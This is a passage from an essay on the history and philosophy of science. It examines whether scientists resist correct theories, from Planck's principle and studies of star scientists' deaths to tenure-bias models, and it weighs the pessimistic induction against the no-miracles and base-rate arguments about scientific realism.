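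| J Harlen Bretz | A giant flood carved part of Washington state | Fits |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar | Early theory of black holes | Half fits |
| Ernst Chladni | Meteorites come from space | Half fits |
| The other six entries | Various | Don't fit |

Even according to the list, two of the six, the pair who invented the transistor and the pair who found the structure of DNA, had not been ridiculed. Svante Arrhenius, who proposed that dissolved salts split into charged particles, barely passed his doctorate. But he sent the thesis to leading chemists, and one, Wilhelm Ostwald, travelled to Sweden to recruit him. Alexander estimates that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

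Alexander worked mainly from short biographies, and at least one of his verdicts is too generous to the establishment. He found no sign that anyone had opposed Christian Doppler, who explained why the pitch of a sound changes when its source moves, but the mathematician Joseph Petzval attacked Doppler's theory before the Vienna Academy of Sciences in 1852. Alexander also admits that his view is hard to refute. If a consensus was wrong and later changed, he can say that science corrected itself, and if nobody in a field doubts the consensus, he can call an outsider who doubts it a crackpot.

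Even Bretz, one of the clear cases, had a gap in his theory. He couldn't say where so much water had come from until the early 1940s, when another geologist found signs that an enormous glacial lake had drained suddenly.

Other well-known examples also give less support than they first seem to for the idea that stubbornness delays acceptance. The historian Nathaniel Comfort found that geneticists accepted McClintock's evidence that genes move in maize but doubted her larger theory that these movements control how a plant develops. Marshall began his work on stomach bacteria in the early 1980s, and in 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for ulcers caused by them, after trials had shown that antibiotics stopped the ulcers from returning. Linus Pauling, a double Nobel laureate, opposed Shechtman and rejected quasicrystals until his death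 in 1994, but crystallographers had changed their official definition of a crystal to include them two years earlier.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change* that scientists adopt new theories quickly once they are well supported. Joseph Priestley believed in phlogiston to the end of his life, but most chemists accepted Antoine Lavoisier's theory of burning within a few years of its completion. Darwin's colleagues likewise accepted the core of his theory soon after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859.

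Mercier is right about evolution itself, the claim that species descend from common ancestors. But natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how this happens, remained in dispute for longer than a working life, until biologists combined it with genetics in the 1930s and 1940s. This delay doesn't show stubbornness, since Darwin had no sound theory of inheritance and physicists thought the Earth was too young. The speed of acceptance does, however, depend on which part of a theory one chooses.

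Planck's own experience also fits his principle poorly. His remark concerned his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that heat doesn't flow from cold to hot by itself, and not resistance to quantum theory, as a contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) suggests. The sociologist Peter Messeri found that Planck's view prevailed in little more than ten years. Ostwald, one of his main opponents, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the argument, was fourteen years older.

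### Do older scientists hold out longer?

If new theories win through new people, as Planck's principle holds, young scientists should accept them sooner than old ones. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested this on Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Among the great majority who had accepted evolution by the end of that period, age in 1859 made no difference to how soon they did so. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it, so Hektoen International's summary that age had no influence on acceptance is slightly too strong.

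The ten-year gap supports Planck's view, but age is a crude measure of stubbornness. Older naturalists had more to lose by changing their minds, and they may also have known more facts that seemed to count against Darwin.

Messeri (1988) ran a more detailed test on plate tectonics. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and recorded the year each began to work on the assumption that the continents move. The early adopters were older. Those who had switched by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't, and those who switched in 1964 were 23 years ahead. After 1966, when the evidence from the seafloor became strong, the gap narrowed and then reversed.

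Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, so scientists with secure positions do it first. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists, who have less invested in the old view, take it up faster. He cites a similar pattern in chemistry, where Lavoisier's first converts in the 1770s were middle-aged and younger chemists became keener than older ones only after 1785. Few people in Messeri's sample switched early, so the exact gaps are uncertain. His measure also records only what scientists pursued in print, so a young geologist who privately believed in drift but published on safer subjects would count as a non-adopter.

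Contrary to Planck's account, older scientists didn't hold out longest at first, but resistance may still have mattered if a hostile climate kept younger scientists quiet. Messeri's data can't show how many young scientists stayed silent from fear and how many weren't convinced.

A rough calculation also counts against Planck's principle in these cases. If careers last 35 years and a field stays the same size, about 3% of its members leave each year, so newcomers would have replaced about 11% of geologists between 1966 and 1970. Even if the field also grew by 7% a year, newcomers would have made up less than a third of it by 1970, when almost everyone accepted plate tectonics. Most of the change must have come from geologists changing their minds.

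Older researchers seem less adventurous in general. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analysed the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, were the most likely to do so. But most new ideas fail, so being slow to try them is different from resisting correct ones.

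All tests of this kind also start from a theory that was eventually accepted, so they would miss any correct theory that older scientists suppressed for good.

### When a leading scientist dies

The best-known recent study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), takes its title from a shortened version of Planck's remark. Among 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, the researchers identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They grouped papers by subject into more than 34,000 narrow subfields and compared those that had lost a star scientist with similar ones whose star was still alive. The two groups showed no sign of a difference in the years before the deaths. Because the date of a death has little to do with the state of a subfield, any difference afterwards is probably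 an effect of the death.

After the death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years the outsiders' gain had made up for the collaborators' loss. The number of outsiders' papers in the most-cited 1% of the literature rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they drew on more recent research.

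Outsiders seem to have kept away from subfields that a famous scientist dominated, though the stars were probably not blocking them deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three were journal editors. After a star's death, outsiders' output rose by about 13% if the star was in the more-cited half of the group, and by an uncertain 4% if the star was in the less-cited half. Outsiders also tended to enter less when the star's collaborators held influential positions, although many of these differences are too small to be sure of.

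The study by Azoulay and colleagues is the strongest evidence that individual scientists affect the course of research, but it gives little evidence on whether they resist the truth. It counted papers and grants, so it measured which subjects people pursued. An outsider may avoid a star's subject because the star will probably solve the interesting problems first. The study found no sign that the newcomers overturned the subfield's accepted views. The newcomers also wrote no more papers overall, so their extra work in the star's subfield replaced work in others. The study covered only the life sciences. Planck was writing about opponents of a new theory, and nobody knows how many of the 452 stars were opposing one.

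The study does help show how correct theories can be neglected. If a leading figure discourages outsiders from bringing in new ideas, some inexpensive tests won't be run, and evidence for a correct theory will come later than it could have.

### How a slight bias can keep a false theory in place

In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), the economists Akerlof and Michaillat use a mathematical model to show that a mild preference for one's own side can make a false paradigm persist, not just delay acceptance of a better one. The idea came from experiments in Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s, in which researchers put two species of flour beetle in jars together. One species always died out, but sometimes it was the fitter one. The beetles ate the other species' eggs a little more readily than their own, so whichever species became common enough went on to win.

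In the model, scientists with permanent jobs, known as tenured scientists, play the part of the adult beetles:

1. Two theories compete, one better than the other, and nobody knows which is better. Each tenured scientist believes one of them and never switches.
2. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's theory, do research based on it and then apply for tenure.
3. A tenured scientist chosen at random judges each candidate. An unbiased judge looks only at the quality of the research. The better theory leads to better research on average, but luck and talent matter too, so the judge makes mistakes.
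4. Now add bias. A judge is somewhat more likely to approve a candidate who shares the judge's theory, and somewhat less likely to approve one who doesn't.

The power of a field is the chance that an unbiased judge would turn down a candidate who holds the worse theory. Power is low if the available evidence can't reveal the theory's faults, or if judges don't use the evidence they have.

The assumption about bias is realistic. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat 2017), an earlier version of the paper, cites research showing that academics favour their own school of thought at every stage from admission to tenure. In one of the cited studies, the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 reviewers to judge manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. Reviewers rated a manuscript much more harshly when the results went against their own views.

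Suppose that unbiased judges would refuse 40% of candidates who hold the better theory and 50% of those who hold the worse one, so the field's power is 50%. Gaining tenure then favours the better theory by a likelihood ratio of only 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. If the bias is 20%, judges refuse candidates who hold the better theory 20% less often when they agree with them and 20% more often when they don't. They approve candidates who hold the worse theory 20% more often when they agree with them and 20% less often when they don't.

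If s is the share of tenured scientists who hold the better theory, the average effect of the bias is to multiply these chances by

0.8 × s + 1.2 × (1 − s) = 1.2 − 0.4 × s

The chances of getting tenure are therefore

better theory: 1 − 0.4 × (1.2 − 0.4 × s)

worse theory: 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.4 × s)

The two are equal when s is 0.22. Above that share the better theory gains ground, and below it the better theory loses ground. The last column of this table shows what happens if new evidence raises the power from 50% to 60%:

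| Share holding the better theory | Tenure rate, better theory | Tenure rate, worse theory | Tenure rate, worse theory, with higher power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 58% | 46% |
| 22% | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 66% | 42% | 34% |

A new theory usually begins with few supporters. If 10% of tenured scientists hold the better theory, nine in ten judges are against its candidates, which outweighs the candidates' better research. The theory's share of tenured scientists then shrinks, making the next round of judging harder for its candidates. The false theory can last indefinitely, even though its supporters are no more biased than anyone else. With a power of 60%, the better theory wins whatever share of scientists it starts with.

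For any chance a of refusing a better-theory candidate, any chance b of approving a worse-theory one, and any bias e, the share that the better theory needs is

½ × [1 − (1 − a − b) ÷ ((a + b) × e)]

When this value is negative, the better theory always wins. That happens whenever the power exceeds a + e ÷ (1 + e), which is about 57% in the example.

The trap is weaker than it looks, because the model assumes that nobody ever changes their mind, which is the most extreme version of Planck's principle. Suppose the field stays the same size and careers last thirty years. Even with no bias, the better theory in this example would take about 360 years to grow from a 10% share to half. Geologists accepted plate tectonics in about four years. With the bias, the better theory's share falls from 10%, but so slowly that it would hold steady if about one in 4,000 supporters of the worse theory changed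 their mind each year. A stronger bias would make the trap harder to escape, and Akerlof and Michaillat point out that the same process could operate in hiring, grants and journals. But the false theory can last only if hardly anyone finds the evidence persuasive, which is most likely where the evidence is poor.

### When bias gets in the way of testing

In this model, the better theory loses only when the evidence is weak, the judges are biased, and it starts with few supporters. If the judges are fair, weak evidence only delays its success, and if the evidence is strong, it wins despite biased judges. Anything that makes a theory hard to check, such as coarse instruments or a rival that predicts the same results, lowers a field's power and so gives bias more influence. Showing that a theory was hard to test therefore does not show that stubbornness played no part in its rejection.

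The paper's historical examples vary in quality. It says that belief in Copernicus's system spread quickly after Galileo's observations of Venus and Jupiter, but Tycho's system accounted for those observations just as well. It also cites Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy can produce more than people are willing and able to buy. Leading economists dismissed the idea until the Depression of the 1930s and the work of John Maynard Keynes. Economists still argue about how much of Keynes was right, so this is a doubtful example of a correct idea being rejected.

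Bloodletting is a better example of stubbornness delaying acceptance. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness were 76% more likely to die than those bled later. John Hughes Bennett of Edinburgh reported in the 1860s that none of 105 patients he treated without bleeding had died, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. Yet a leading medical textbook still recommended local bleeding for robust patients in 1909, and later editions did so as late as 1942.

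Doctors had some reason to doubt the early figures. Louis had only 77 patients, and a gap that large between the death rates would arise by chance about one time in twelve. He had also bled everyone, so he was comparing early with late bleeding. Bennett's perfect record suggests that his patients were less ill than the earlier ones. But the medical historian John Harley Warner, whom the paper cites, found that doctors objected mainly to the method itself. They thought it was their duty to judge each patient from experience, and would not give up a treatment because of somebody else's numbers, so better numbers would not have helped much.

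Surgeons who treated breast cancer went further and opposed the test. From the 1890s the standard operation in America was radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. In 1961 George Crile of the Cleveland Clinic compared matched patients and reported that women who had much smaller operations survived just as well. Surgeons could reasonably hesitate, because Crile had not assigned the operations at random and women would die if he was wrong. In 1968, 86% of breast cancer operations were still radical mastectomies.

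The surgeons were unreasonable to resist the trial that would have settled the matter. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal compared using such trials to choose treatments to playing "Russian roulette" with patients' lives. Surgeons also controlled entry to their profession, and trainees qualified by performing radical mastectomies well, so Crile's results had no effect on who became a surgeon.

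A large randomised trial began about ten years after Crile's paper, and in 1981 it confirmed that the smaller operation was no more dangerous. Roughly half of the twenty years between the paper and this result went on recruiting patients and waiting to see how long they lived, and this would have taken as long even if every surgeon had been eager. Much of the other half went on getting surgeons to allow the trial.

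## What discarded theories imply about accepted ones

American surgeons routinely performed radical mastectomies for about eighty years, and most geologists taught for decades that the continents do not move. Both professions were confident and wrong, which raises the question of how much of what scientists accept today will also be discarded.

In Paris in the 1890s, critics announced the bankruptcy of science because its theories never seemed to last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physiologist Charles Richet replied that pessimists have a poor record too. In 1823 two scientists who had failed to isolate the substance that colours blood declared it almost certain that nobody ever would, but forty years later chemists had isolated and analysed haemoglobin. Henri Poincaré told a congress of physicists in 1900 that the public saw "ruins accumulated on ruins" and did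 not notice that part of each theory survived.

Philosophers now frame this argument as a debate about scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Antirealists agree that these theories work, but see no good reason to believe the theories' claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons.

### Laudan's list of successful false theories

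Realists usually argue that a theory is probably close to the truth if it explains a lot and its predictions come out right. In response, Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed twelve theories that had been successful in this sense but whose central objects do not exist. They include theories of the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, the vital forces that physiologists once used to explain living bodies, and caloric, the weightless fluid that many chemists took heat to be.

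The ether is probably the hardest case for realists. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a Paris prize competition. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which he thought absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel thought the waves travelled through an ether, which physicists today believe does not exist. Laudan adds that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

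Some theories about real things failed for a long time. Atoms exist, but atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it. Laudan also mentions the geologists who denied that continents move. Their science was successful by any ordinary standard between 1920 and 1960, although they were wrong about how mountains and oceans form.

Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects exist, one could find half a dozen whose objects don't. Many philosophers have built an argument on this, the pessimistic induction:

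1. Many past theories were successful.
2. Most of those theories were false.
3. Present theories resemble them in every way that matters.
4. So most present theories are probably false too.

Philosophers disagree about whether Laudan meant to argue this. On another reading, he used the old theories only as counterexamples to the claim that success shows a theory to be true. If the modern theory of heat is true, the caloric theory is false, yet it succeeded, so success alone can't show that the modern theory is true. This argument seems to work without counting how many successful theories were false, but only if realists claim that success always indicates truth. They normally claim that it usually does, and a dozen exceptions undermine that claim only if they make up a large share of successful theories.

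Realists have tried to remove the worst exceptions by restricting their claim to mature sciences. Laudan answered that the ether came from nineteenth-century mathematical physics, which is as mature as any science. The restriction still excludes several other theories on his list, because nobody would say that doctors had as much evidence for the four bodily humours as they now have for germs. The encyclopedia makes the related objection that the induction gives every successful theory the same low probability however much evidence supports it, which would make gathering evidence pointless.

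### Whether the dead theories are typical

A list of discarded theories can't show that most theories are discarded, because whoever compiled it was looking for discarded ones. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tried to use a random sample instead. Mizrahi searched dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a reference book on the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then picked forty of the 1,046 resulting entries at random. Mizrahi judged that scientists still accept 32 of the forty, dispute five and have abandoned three.

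Mizrahi is right about the lists, but the sample also has problems. Dictionaries of present-day physics and chemistry mostly describe what scientists now believe, so surviving theories were bound to dominate the sample. Many of the entries, such as oxidation and electric potential, aren't theories. Some of the sorting is also doubtful. Mizrahi puts jumping genes among the disputed entries, although geneticists accept that genes move, and counts the multiverse as disputed in one sample and current in another. Wray called an earlier sample of Mizrahi's preliminary, and that description still applies.

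The philosopher Marc Lange pointed out in 2002 that even a complete list could mislead, because a few fields that often change their minds can account for most of the discarded theories. Suppose that ten fields each accept one theory. Nine of them keep theirs for good, and the tenth replaces its theory twenty times. A historian will count thirty accepted theories, of which twenty were discarded. Yet at any moment, nine of the ten theories then accepted would last. Inferring from the twenty discarded theories that most current ones will also be discarded is a mistake Lange called the turnover fallacy.

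A pessimist can repair the argument by claiming instead that, at most dates in the past, most of the theories scientists then accepted later proved false. That may well be true of medicine in 1700, but Laudan's list doesn't establish it for any date, since it leaves out what else scientists believed at the time. Lange's point also suggests judging each field by its own record. Someone who knows in which of the ten fields scientists keep replacing their theories has good reason to distrust that field but little reason to distrust the others.

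### Whether modern science is different

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that pessimists look at the wrong period. The amount of scientific work has doubled every fifteen to twenty years, so scientists did about half of it in the last fifteen to twenty years and about three quarters in the last thirty to forty. They abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during roughly the first 5% of all scientific work. In Fahrbach's view, a fair sample would weight each period by the work done in it, so most of the sample would come from recent decades, when the best theories have been stable.

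Wray replied in 2013 that earlier generations could have argued the same way. When the amount of scientific work doubles at a steady rate, most of it is always recent. A physicist in 1890 could have said that scientists had done most of their work within living memory and that Newton's mechanics had stood throughout, but would have been wrong to conclude that it would last. Wray thinks realists still have to find a relevant difference between past and present theories.

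Fahrbach could answer that the amount of testing is such a difference, since a theory that has survived thirty times as many experiments has had thirty times as many chances to fail. But most scientists use accepted theories without testing them. A chemist who relies on the periodic table every day will rarely run an experiment that could overthrow it. The recent period has not been entirely stable either. In the 1960s, geologists abandoned the theory that continents are fixed. If the amount of scientific work has doubled every twenty years, scientists had by then done about an eighth of all their work to date, which puts the change well after Fahrbach's first 5%.

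### Theories that nobody has thought of

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among those they considered. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that it often wasn't. In one of his examples, Charles Darwin suggested in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Darwin seems never to have seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grow from the same line of reproductive cells, which is closer to the modern account. The evidence of the time would have supported that idea about as well as his own.

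Astronomers of the 1870s could attribute the drift in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet or a belt of small bodies, but nobody could yet propose the correct explanation, curved space and time. An astronomer who carefully tested every available explanation would have ended up with a false one or none.

Stanford's induction is about scientists rather than theories. He thinks able scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine alternatives that their successors accepted, so scientists today are probably failing in the same way. This argument doesn't depend on how many theories were discarded or how old they were, so Lange's and Fahrbach's objections have less force against it.

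The usual reply is that scientists today overlook less because there are far more of them, competing harder and using better methods. They probably do overlook less, but nobody has measured how much less. Mizrahi has also argued that realists can interpret Stanford's historical cases in their own favour. The worry seems most serious for theories that scientists reach mainly by elimination and whose objects are far beyond direct observation, such as theories of the universe's first moments. It is much less serious for the claim that matter consists of atoms, because many independent methods support it and microscopes can now image atoms.

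### What survives when a theory falls

Poincaré's example of survival was Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects at each angle. They reappeared unchanged in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although the account of what was vibrating had changed completely. In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed the idea into selective realism. They hold that evidence supports only the parts of a theory that were needed to make its successful predictions, and that later scientists have generally kept those parts.

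Stanford objects that realists decide which parts of a discarded theory made it succeed by looking for the parts that survived. If they use today's theory to decide both what was true in the old one and what made it succeed, the two will always match. Psillos replies that one can study an old derivation without relying on later theories. For example, a historian can check which assumptions Fresnel used in his calculation of reflected light.

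That is a fair reply, but it has to be checked case by case, and some cases don't fit it well. Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have drawn up newer lists of false theories that produced impressive predictions. Vickers's twenty entries include Bode's rule, which gave nearly the right distances for Uranus and Ceres. No part of the rule that could explain this success has survived, so the best explanation is luck.

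Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, looks for something weaker that physicists always keep when they replace a theory. Any theory sorts regions of space and time into groups, putting two regions in the same group if it gives them the same observable description. Gyenis calls this sorting the theory's empirical structure. A later theory preserves the structure if it never groups together two regions that the earlier theory separated. For example, Newton's theory puts a region where a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun in a different group from one where the planet moves at a constant speed, and so does Einstein's.

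Gyenis argues that later theories in physics have preserved the empirical structure of earlier ones, and that future theories probably will too. This optimistic induction is compatible with the pessimistic one, because physicists could keep every observable distinction while changing their minds about what the world consists of. It offers some reassurance to engineers but less to realists, who want to know whether things like electrons exist.

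### Whether success would be a miracle

The main argument for realism is the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to within one part in a billion. It would be very strange for calculations about electrons to be this accurate if nothing like electrons existed.

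Antirealists such as Bas van Fraassen answer that scientists throw out theories that fail, so the success of the remaining ones is no surprise. Jarrett Leplin objected that this explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular one is successful. If a club admits only tall people, its rules explain why its members are tall, but not why any one of them grew tall. The selection argument also works better for old tests than for new ones, because scientists can't have selected a theory for passing a test that nobody had thought of.

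A theory can also succeed by chance, as Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, shows with a case from the physics of metals. Good conductors of electricity also conduct heat well. If you divide a metal's thermal conductivity by its electrical conductivity and its temperature, you get nearly the same number for most metals, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. In 1900 Paul Drude derived this regularity by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny particles that obey classical physics. In his theory,

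thermal ÷ electrical conductivity = (m × c × v²) ÷ (3 × n × e²)

Here m and e are the electron's mass and charge, n is the number of electrons in a given volume, c is their heat capacity (the heat needed to warm them by one degree) and v² is the average of their squared speeds. Classical physics overestimates c about a hundredfold at room temperature and underestimates v² by about the same factor. The errors nearly cancel, so the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, about half the measured value. Drude also made a mistake in calculating the electrical conductivity, which doubled his answer to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, very close to the measured value. In the late 1920s, Arnold Sommerfeld used quantum mechanics to get 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ without these errors.

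Pizzochero observes that realists and antirealists alike treat a coincidence of this kind as too absurd to consider, but Drude's matching number is one. It damages the no-miracles argument less than it might, because Drude was right that electrons carry both current and heat. His theory also failed another test. He assumed such a large heat capacity for the electrons that metals should have taken noticeably more heat to warm up than physicists knew they did. A false theory can match one number by luck, but it is much less likely to pass many unrelated tests that way.

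### The base-rate objection

The no-miracles argument assumes that false theories rarely succeed. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson pointed out that this isn't enough, because the conclusion also depends on how many theories are false. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) applies the objection to both realists and pessimists.

Suppose that 1% of theories are true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, 10 are true and succeed, and about 50 of the 990 false ones succeed. The chance that a successful theory is true is therefore 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. This is much higher than 1%, but the theory is still probably false. Ignoring the initial 1% is called the base-rate fallacy. Psychologists have found that doctors make the same mistake when they interpret a positive test for a rare disease.

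Magnus and Callender show how easily an argument can assume a base rate without anyone noticing. In their version of the no-miracles argument, a theory has a 95% chance of succeeding if it is true, a 5% chance if it is false, and a 90% chance overall. A successful theory then has a 99.7% chance of being true. But these figures are consistent only if about 94% of theories are true to begin with.

The pessimistic induction has the same flaw, as Peter Lewis argued in 2001. In the example with 1,000 theories, there are about five successful false theories for every successful true one, close to Laudan's half a dozen. The ratio is this high because most theories proposed in the past were false, even though 95% of the false ones failed. A historian who saw only the successes might wrongly conclude that success has little to do with truth. If 20% of the theories proposed today are true, and success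 is as reliable as before, 200 true and 40 false theories out of 1,000 will succeed, and a successful theory will have a 0.83 probability of being true.

Magnus and Callender conclude that neither argument can work. If we knew the share of true theories, we would already have other grounds for believing them and wouldn't need the argument from success. If we don't know it, we have to assume a figure, and realists and antirealists will assume different ones. Magnus and Callender recommend arguing about one thing at a time, as physicists did with atoms. Jean Perrin's experiments persuaded physicists that atoms exist, and nobody in that debate argued that theories about atoms usually turn out to be true.

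The advice is good, but the dilemma is too simple. People can know a base rate roughly, and find it useful, without knowing which theories are true, just as a drug company can know that about one drug in ten will win approval without knowing which ones will.

Other philosophers deny that realists commit a fallacy at all:

- Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, says that the objection treats a theory as a random draw from a population, which it isn't.
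- *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people can neglect a base rate only if they have access to it, and that nobody has access to this one.
- *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) holds that realists make no claim about theories in general, only about a small group of well-established ones.

Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, is not persuaded by an earlier defence of the no-miracles argument. He maintains that it is naturally an argument about probabilities and still commits the base-rate fallacy. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, also doubts that a purely probabilistic version can work. The reply that nobody knows the base rate is the weakest of the three replies, since a patient can't tell what a positive test means without knowing how rare the disease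 is.

### Candidates and accepted theories

The reply about well-established theories is the most useful, because theories become well established by passing tests. This means nearly all accepted theories can be true even if nearly all proposed theories are false. In the example, 1% of candidate theories are true. The share rises to 17% among those that have passed one test, and further independent tests raise it to about 80% after the second and about 99% after the third.

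Magnus and Callender point out that success can't distinguish true accepted theories from false ones. Scientists chose these theories because they succeeded, so nearly all of them are successful, whether they are true or not. But the tests they passed before they were accepted can still be evidence that they are true. Whether accepted theories are mostly true depends on how hard those tests were for a false theory to pass.

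Some false theories can pass every test anyone can run. Lorentz's ether theory, in its finished form, gave the same predictions as Einstein's. Suppose 2 of the 990 false theories in the example match the true ones in every prediction that existing instruments can check. Even after a hundred tests, 10 true theories and 2 false ones will survive, and the probability that a survivor is true will stay at about 0.83. If Stanford is right about unconceived alternatives, they limit this probability in the same way, and nobody knows how low the limit is.

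The limit matters much more to people who want to know what the world is made of than to those who only use a theory's ordinary predictions, which are the same either way.

### Estimating the base rate from a field's record

Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, found a way to estimate the base rate, the share of theories in a field that are true, without first deciding which ones are true. They concede that the no miracles argument fails when realists argue from one successful theory. But if realists argue from how often theories in a field succeed, that frequency puts a lower limit on the base rate.

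Let R be the share of tested theories in the field that succeed, and k the chance that a false theory succeeds. Successes come from true theories and from false ones. The true ones can contribute no more than the share of theories that are true, and the false ones no more than k. So

R ≤ share true + k

and therefore

share true ≥ R − k

If 40% of a field's theories succeed and no more than 5% of false theories do, at least 35% of its theories must be true. The next table assumes that true theories always succeed and that exactly 5% of false ones do:

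| Theories that succeed | Theories that are true | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.79 |
| 40% | 37% | 0.92 |

The first row is essentially the earlier example, in which about 6% of theories succeed. A field can have both a high success rate and a tiny share of true theories only if false theories succeed often.

Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends this approach against two objections. One is that the success of old theories is no evidence that a new one on the same subject will succeed, just as a few fairly good weather forecasters in ancient Greece would be no reason to expect the next one to do well. Nyström answers that without information that sets the newcomer apart, the group's record gives the best available estimate of its chances, and that this estimate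 will fall if newcomers start to fail. Usually, though, scientists have such information. Physicists in 1913 could not expect most of the new theories of gravity to succeed, however well Newton's had done, because the new ones contradicted one another.

The other objection concerns fields with many incompatible theories. Suppose that a field's theories fall into four equally large families and only one family can contain true theories, so at most a quarter of the theories are true. If half of the field's theories succeed, the formula with k at 5% gives an impossible result, that at least 45% are true. Nyström replies that the method isn't at fault, because the figures only show that k must be larger. For half the theories to succeed when at most a quarter are true, at least a third of the false ones must succeed.

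That reply is correct, but the result depends heavily on k, the chance that a false theory succeeds. If 40% of theories succeed and k is 20%, only a quarter of theories are true, and the chance that a successful one is true falls from 0.92 to 0.63. Laudan's examples are all evidence that k is larger than realists think. Dawid and Hartmann don't claim to know k, so they have shown that the no-miracles argument can be valid, but not that its premises are true. R, the share of theories that succeed, is also hard to measure, because unsuccessful theories often leave no record and people disagree about what counts as one theory.

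### Trusting string theory before any test

Richard Dawid has also used a field's record to argue for trusting an untested theory. In a 2013 book he proposed three reasons why many physicists are confident in string theory although it has no experimental support. Physicists have looked hard for another theory that unites gravity with the other forces, and have found nothing as good. String theory has solved problems it was not designed to solve. Earlier theories in particle physics with both features, above all the Standard Model, later passed their tests.

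The argument from missing alternatives rests on a sound point about probability. Suppose that a search for alternatives to a theory has a 90% chance of failing if few exist and a 30% chance if many do. A failed search then favours "few" by 3 to 1. But the second figure depends on how hard people looked. If most of the jobs and students go to string theorists, as Abraham Loeb feared in describing theory bubbles, a search might fail 60% of the time even if many alternatives exist, and the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1. Stanford's cases give another reason for caution, since nineteenth-century scientists could also have said that they had found no alternative.

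Critics have objected more to the conclusion than to the probabilities. The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in *Nature* in 2014 that exempting theories such as string theory from experimental tests would damage physics and the public's trust in it. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory of gravity, said that physicists have always used arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but that calling them confirmation blurs the difference between a promising theory and an established one. Dawid replied that he meant confirmation in the statistical sense, in which any evidence that raises a theory's probability, even slightly, confirms it.

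The record he relies on is also mixed. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, many theorists thought they had excellent reasons, though no direct evidence, to expect new particles at about the energy of the Higgs boson. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the others they had hoped for. If the record includes such disappointments, the three reasons are still good grounds for pursuing string theory, but not for accepting it.

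### Counting the failures of a modern consensus

The most direct way to judge accepted theories is to count how many have failed. Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* makes a rough attempt. Scott Alexander wanted to know how likely it was that climate scientists were nearly all wrong, so he looked for similar failures in other fields. He counted a case only if it met four conditions:

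- It happened after 1900.
- It concerned one of a field's fundamental theories.
- Scientists refused to listen to a well-known correct view, which people mostly outside the field were pressing on them.
- Everyone now agrees that the scientists were wrong.

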